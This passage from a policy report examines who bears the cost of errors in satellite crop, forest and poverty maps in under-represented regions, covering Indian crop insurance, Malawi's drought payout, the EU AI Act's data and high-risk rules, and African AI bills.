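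Their article also describes Makhan Singh Mewada, a farmer in Sehore who lost more than a third of his soybean crop in 2025 to rain and animals. A year after he filed a claim, he had received neither money nor news from the insurer. The reason is not documented, but it could be a wrong yield estimate, a good average yield in his village or an administrative delay.

In July 2026 Madhya Pradesh transferred Rs 14.6 billion to 1.05 million other farmers for the 2025 monsoon season, an average of almost Rs 14,000 each, according to IANS's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026). The money came months after the harvest, which weakens the argument that satellites make payment fast. Chouhan had told parliament in March that insurers would owe 12% interest on claims not settled within 21 days, as News On AIR's *Govt Modifies Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana to Ensure Transparency*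 (2026) reports. This penalty covers only late payment, so it does not help a farmer whose yield estimate is wrong.

At a public discussion in May 2026, Vinaykumar Awate, an agriculture director in Maharashtra, said that satellite and crop-cutting yields differed enormously in some districts. He called for independent analysis, according to Down To Earth's *Can technology make India's crop insurance payouts more accurate* (2026). In August the Press Information Bureau nevertheless credited YES-TECH and a new weather network with making settlements "faster, fairer, and more transparent". Independent crop cutting in a random sample of villages, run by neither insurers nor local officials, would directly test whether settlements are fairer.

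### Errors in both directions

A model can also err in favour of the farmer or the insured government, and somebody still bears the cost. If a map shows forest as farmland in 2020, an importer may buy coffee from land that a grower cleared afterwards. If a drought model exaggerates the damage, the insurer pays too much. ARC had passed more than half of its 2015–16 drought risk to other insurers, so they would have shared the loss from any overpayment. Governments could also have faced higher premiums later.

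In India, a yield estimate that is too low costs insurers first but can raise future premiums. Farmers pay only 2% of the sum insured for most monsoon crops and 1.5% for winter crops, according to NewKerala's *MP Cabinet Approves Rs 11,608 Crore Crop Insurance Scheme for 5 Years* (2026), and the central and state governments pay the rest of the premium. Taxpayers would therefore bear much of the eventual cost.

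| Case | Direction of error | Who loses | Evidence of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU forest map | Coffee farm shown as forest | Grower, through lost sales or extra checks | Map error documented, financial loss predicted |
| EU forest map | Forest shown as farmland | Forest and the people who depend on it | Predicted |
| Malawi drought model | Too few people affected | Government and hungry households | Documented: payout eight months late |
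| Malawi drought model | Too many people affected | Insurers, then member governments | Hypothetical |
| Indian yield estimates | Yield too high | Insured farmers | Low or missing payouts documented, cause disputed |
| Indian yield estimates | Yield too low | Insurers, then taxpayers | Alleged for crop cutting, possible for satellites |

Malawi has the clearest documented loss because the insurer found the wrong assumption, corrected it and recalculated the payout. Indian farmers can point to missing money, but they can't show how much a model error cost them without a trusted yield measurement for the same village and season.

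## Who is responsible for errors in under-represented regions

When Malawi's drought policy failed to pay out in 2016, the government and the insurer shared responsibility for using the wrong reference crop. Satellite maps often involve more organisations. A funder pays for labels, a laboratory trains a model, another team uses it to make a map, and a ministry, insurer or importer acts on the result. Often, each has only part of the information needed to find a regional error.

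### What each party can know, test and repair

| Party | Can know | Can test | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label funder | Which regions its grants cover | Label quality, by paying for repeat checks | Gaps in training and reference data |
| Model builder | Where the training labels come from | Accuracy in held-out regions | The model and its documentation |
| Map publisher | How far each mapped place is from the nearest label | The finished map, against a probability sample | Thresholds, masks and warnings |
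| Agency or firm using the map | Which decision depends on the map and what an error costs | The map in its own district | Individual decisions and payments |
| Government | Farm registers, complaints and official statistics | The map against its own field records | Rules, appeals and public reference data |

One organisation can have several of these roles, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaEarth and its published embeddings.

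Often, neither the organisation that knows about a weakness nor the one that could check it on the ground takes responsibility for it. Robinson and colleagues knew that the filter on their global field-boundary map could hide real fields in Ethiopia, but a ministry using the default map would learn this only by reading the documentation. The publisher can't confirm which of the hidden outlines are real fields without help from someone there.

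In Madhya Pradesh, district officials hear farmers' complaints, but other people make the satellite yield estimates for crop insurance. A farmer with a wrong estimate may therefore reach only officials who cannot correct it.

A map's makers largely determine how thoroughly it is tested. Sialelli and colleagues contrast WorldCereal, whose makers used a probability sample, with a canopy height map whose makers evaluated it on their own test set. Their guide quotes an earlier complaint that organisations develop maps "without a shared understanding of best practices".

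Funders can leave a gap too. If a labelling grant ends when the map comes out, nobody has money to test next year's edition.

### An argument for a duty

The case for making someone responsible can be set out in five steps:

1. Map errors concentrate where labelled data are thin.
2. Builders and publishers can foresee this.
3. The people affected did not choose the map and can seldom contest it.
4. Anyone who exposes others to a foreseeable risk that they did not accept owes them reasonable precautions, and a remedy if harm follows.
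5. Whoever profits from a map or acts on it therefore owes the people affected a local test and a way to correct errors.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, while step 4 is the moral principle that turns them into a duty.

Models usually do worse in places unlike their training data, but there are exceptions. The American crop model that Kolluru and colleagues tested was less accurate at Dimmitt, Texas, than at one of the French sites. A shortage of local labels is therefore a good reason to test a map, but it doesn't prove that the map is wrong.

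The developer of a general-purpose embedding can't foresee whether someone will use it to count trees or to rank villages for aid, so testing it for a particular use is the job of whoever chooses that use. But the developer does know which countries supplied the test labels, and therefore where the embedding's accuracy is unknown. The developer can publish a list of those countries without predicting how the embedding will be used.

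Some of the people affected have a say, but usually a weak one. Malawi's government helped design its drought insurance policy, but the villagers who depended on the payout did not. A coffee grower can send an importer evidence about a farm but can't make the importer accept it.

**A free, imperfect map may still be better than none.** In Togo, the phone-based method missed fewer of the poorest people than random choice would have, so a ban on imperfect models would have left more of them without money. This is a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker one against a duty to test, because without a local test nobody knows whether the map is better than the alternative. Most of the global tree-height maps tested in the Mozambican reserve, for example, did worse than a single average height would have.

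Responsibility for testing is also unclear. Publishers of global maps can argue that users should do local checks, since a publisher cannot visit every district. This is largely right for a test tied to one decision, because the agency knows where it will use the map and which errors would do the most harm. But if ten agencies each visit 300 places to test the same map's national accuracy, they make 3,000 visits, when one shared sample of 300 could serve them all. No agency has much reason to pay for a sample that the other nine can use, so a government or donor has to fund it.

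Strict duties could also lead firms to withdraw coverage. Suppose a publisher faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim from one country, an expected cost of $10,000. A publisher that gives its map away earns nothing there, so it has a financial reason to remove the country. A firm with a $200,000 contract there would lose 5% of that revenue and might well stay. Liability is therefore less likely to reduce coverage if it falls on those who earn money from a map or make decisions with it.

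Withdrawing map data for a region can also cause harm if users take the blank area to mean there are no farms. A publisher that is unsure about a region should therefore mark it as untested.

These objections change what the duty requires more than they refute it. Anyone who releases a model or map, even for free, should disclose where its labels come from and where its accuracy is unknown. An agency or firm that uses the map to decide who gets money or access to a market should also test it locally and correct its mistakes. If a poor ministry cannot afford the test, the programme's donor should budget for it.

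### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires the data sets for a high-risk system to take into account whatever is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use, "to the extent required by the intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as of July 2026, after the latest amendments.

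The article requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. This is looser than requiring the data to match the place of use, and the article sets no minimum number of local labels or minimum accuracy for each region. A summary on the same page says that data sets must "reflect" the setting and be "free of errors", but it has no legal force. The article also requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it, to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

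According to *Recital 122*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, regulators should presume that a provider complies with the relevant data-governance measure if it has both trained and tested its system on data that reflect the intended setting. A provider with local test data but no local training data would not get this presumption, although it might still comply.

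For high-risk systems that do not learn from training data, the same quality rules apply only to the test data. If a similar rule had covered Malawi's rule-based drought model, its makers would have had a reason to test it on the 90-day maize that many farmers were growing.

### Which uses count as high-risk

The list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes public benefits and credit scores but not crop insurance or deforestation checks. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. The table applies the list and the examples to uses of satellite maps.

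| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which people get a public cash benefit | Yes | The list covers eligibility for essential public assistance |
| Ranking villages for the same benefit | Unclear | The map assesses places, but the list refers to natural persons |
| Checking a farmer's area-based subsidy | Unclear | The subsidy may not count as essential assistance |
| Scoring a farmer's creditworthiness | Yes | The list covers credit scores for natural persons |
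| Valuing farmland as collateral for a loan | No | The Commission excludes systems that assess only the asset |
| Estimating yields for crop insurance | No | The list covers only life and health insurance |
| Checking coffee imports for deforestation | No | The list does not include it |
| Forecasting floods or wildfires | Usually no | It counts if the system helps decide where to send emergency services |

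The second row matters most for poverty maps. If an EU government ran a programme like Togo's Novissi, the phone model would clearly be high-risk because it assessed individual people. The satellite map excluded whole cantons before that step, but a government could argue that the map assessed only places and was therefore not high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system that ranks applications for income support as high-risk if the ranking materially influences who gets the money or when. A map that prevents a whole canton from applying has at least as much influence, so it should probably be treated as high-risk too. But the guidelines' examples concern applications from individuals, and a court could read the law more narrowly.

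The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) don't settle the matter. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### When the rules apply and how far they reach

None of these data rules applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. They were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

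Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers still had no harmonised standard specifying how much local data makes a data set "sufficiently representative".

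Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers AI systems sold or put into service in the EU, organisations in the EU that use AI, and foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. If a Brazilian company scores coffee farms for an importer in Hamburg, the Act covers the company but exempts it from the data rules, because deforestation checks are not a high-risk use.

If a ministry in Togo uses an American model to choose aid recipients there, the Act doesn't apply. An aid organisation based in Brussels would be covered even when working in Togo, because the Act applies to users established in the EU and doesn't specify where they must use the system. But the organisation's system would be high-risk only if the organisation worked for a public authority. The draft guidelines explain "public authority" through EU case law, which leaves it unclear whether a foreign government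 counts.

The Act also covers affected people only if they are in the EU, so a Togolese villager probably could not claim any rights under it. It exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other rules. Many of the models and maps that researchers publish would therefore be exempt.

The rule on geography could still matter in the tropics, because EU law applies in French overseas territories such as Réunion and Mayotte. A French agency that used a model to assess eligibility for benefits there would need to consider whether data from mainland France suited the islands.

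### Draft laws in Africa and sector rules in India

More than a dozen African countries have adopted national AI policies, but few have drafted AI laws. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write that Kenya and Ethiopia have AI bills and that Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria are considering legislation.

Kenya's AI bill would have let farmers complain to a new AI Commissioner, who would have had powers to register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). It would also have placed extra transparency and accountability duties on high-risk systems (EY, 2026). Penalties included fines of up to 5 million Kenyan shillings or a percentage of annual turnover, and prison terms of up to two years for some offences.

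In October 2026 a Senate committee rejected the bill because it feared that the fines, criminal penalties and compliance duties would drive out local developers. This is the withdrawal objection, though the committee was making a prediction, with no law in force to show how firms would respond. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable because many Kenyan AI firms are small start-ups that adapt open-source tools. These start-ups may also be best placed to collect local labels.

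In December a Kenyan Senate committee recommended that AI legislation wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Kenya already has a data protection law, but such laws protect information about identifiable people, so a wrong crop map of a whole district may fall outside it. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 promises data sets for training local models (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*). These could help fill the gaps in labels, but they give a farmer no right to challenge a map.

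Nigeria's bill would require annual impact assessments for high-stakes AI in finance and public administration, according to WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026). In January 2026 WeeTracker expected the bill to become law by March, but in June Yilma and Mutung'u still described Nigeria as considering legislation.

Yilma and Mutung'u doubt that more laws would help without better enforcement. Many African countries passed data protection laws but either never set up the regulator or underfunded it. They also criticise Kenya and Ethiopia for adopting the EU's risk categories without first asking how people use AI locally and who bears the harm. A copied list would have the same gaps as the European one. The use of AI in crop insurance matters little to most European households, but a wrong yield estimate can cost an uninsured or underpaid farming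 family much of its income.

In India, the crop insurance scheme's rules matter most to an insured farmer. They set a minimum weight for satellite yield estimates and penalise late payment, but neither rule requires anyone to check the model in the farmer's own district.

### Documentation and local tests before purchase

Some researchers already publish accuracy by country, and these figures can differ greatly from a global score, as Kerner and colleagues found for Dynamic World in Africa. An agency that saw both would have good reason to look for another map, but there is little evidence on whether agencies choose differently when they have such figures. The minimum test report described earlier would help only if somebody with the power to reject a map reads it.

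A purchase contract can let the buyer refuse to pay for an inaccurate map. For example, a ministry could visit 100 randomly chosen crop fields and pay only if the map shows at least 80 of them as cropland. A map that finds 70% of cropland would pass this test about 2% of the time, and one that finds 85% would fail about 7% of the time. With 50 fields and a pass mark of 40, these chances rise to about 8% and 12%.

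The ministry, not the seller, has to choose the fields. It should find them without using the map, because a sample drawn from the map's cropland would exclude any cropland that the map misses. It also needs a second sample from land that the map marks as cropland, because otherwise a map that labels the whole country as cropland would pass.

The best evidence for testing before use comes from tuberculosis screening. In a local pilot for the South African Vukuzazi survey, the team found that the X-ray software's threshold was unsuitable and corrected it before the main survey, which led to many more laboratory tests. Map buyers could likewise test and adjust the threshold locally wherever a model gives each pixel a probability.

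### Appeals and field checks

Malawi's case shows that an appeal can get a model corrected, but also how badly an improvised appeal can work. The payout came eight months late, after the press, campaigners and the government applied pressure that a village or a single farmer could not have.

India's agriculture minister ordered field checks in November 2025 in response to a scandal, but farmers need a procedure they can start themselves. A workable one would tell them the yield estimate for their village, give them a short period to challenge it and send someone independent to look at the crop. The inspection would have to happen before harvest, because afterwards there is nothing left in the field to measure.

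Appeals reveal only errors that people notice and have the means to challenge. In Togo, most eligible people never tried to register, and they would be unlikely to appeal. So an agency should also check a random sample of the people or places it turned down. If it visits 200 rejected households and finds that 30 qualify, about 15% of its rejections are wrong. In a programme that rejected 100,000 households, that would be around 15,000 wrong rejections.

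Regional errors also tend to affect neighbours together. If a model is wrong about one village's late-sown maize, it is probably wrong about the next village's too. When several appeals from one district succeed, the agency should recheck the whole district instead of correcting only the results of the farmers who appealed.

### Paying for reference data

Donors have paid for labels in under-represented regions, with mixed results. The Kenyan helmet project produced thousands of checked points but not a reliable maize map of Nakuru County. The reference points that Kerner and colleagues collected in eight African countries have arguably been more influential, because other teams have used them to test new maps. But AlphaEarth's developers also used many of them for training, leaving fewer for independent checks.

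Funders could prevent this by holding back part of each new data set. An independent body would keep those labels private, check submitted maps against them and publish the scores. It would also need money for repeat visits.

allAfrica's *AI and Blockchain Are Coming to African Farms* (2026) points out that farmers have limited power over how others use their data. But a funder could require, as a condition of its grant, that farmers who let surveyors record their fields can later see what the map shows there.
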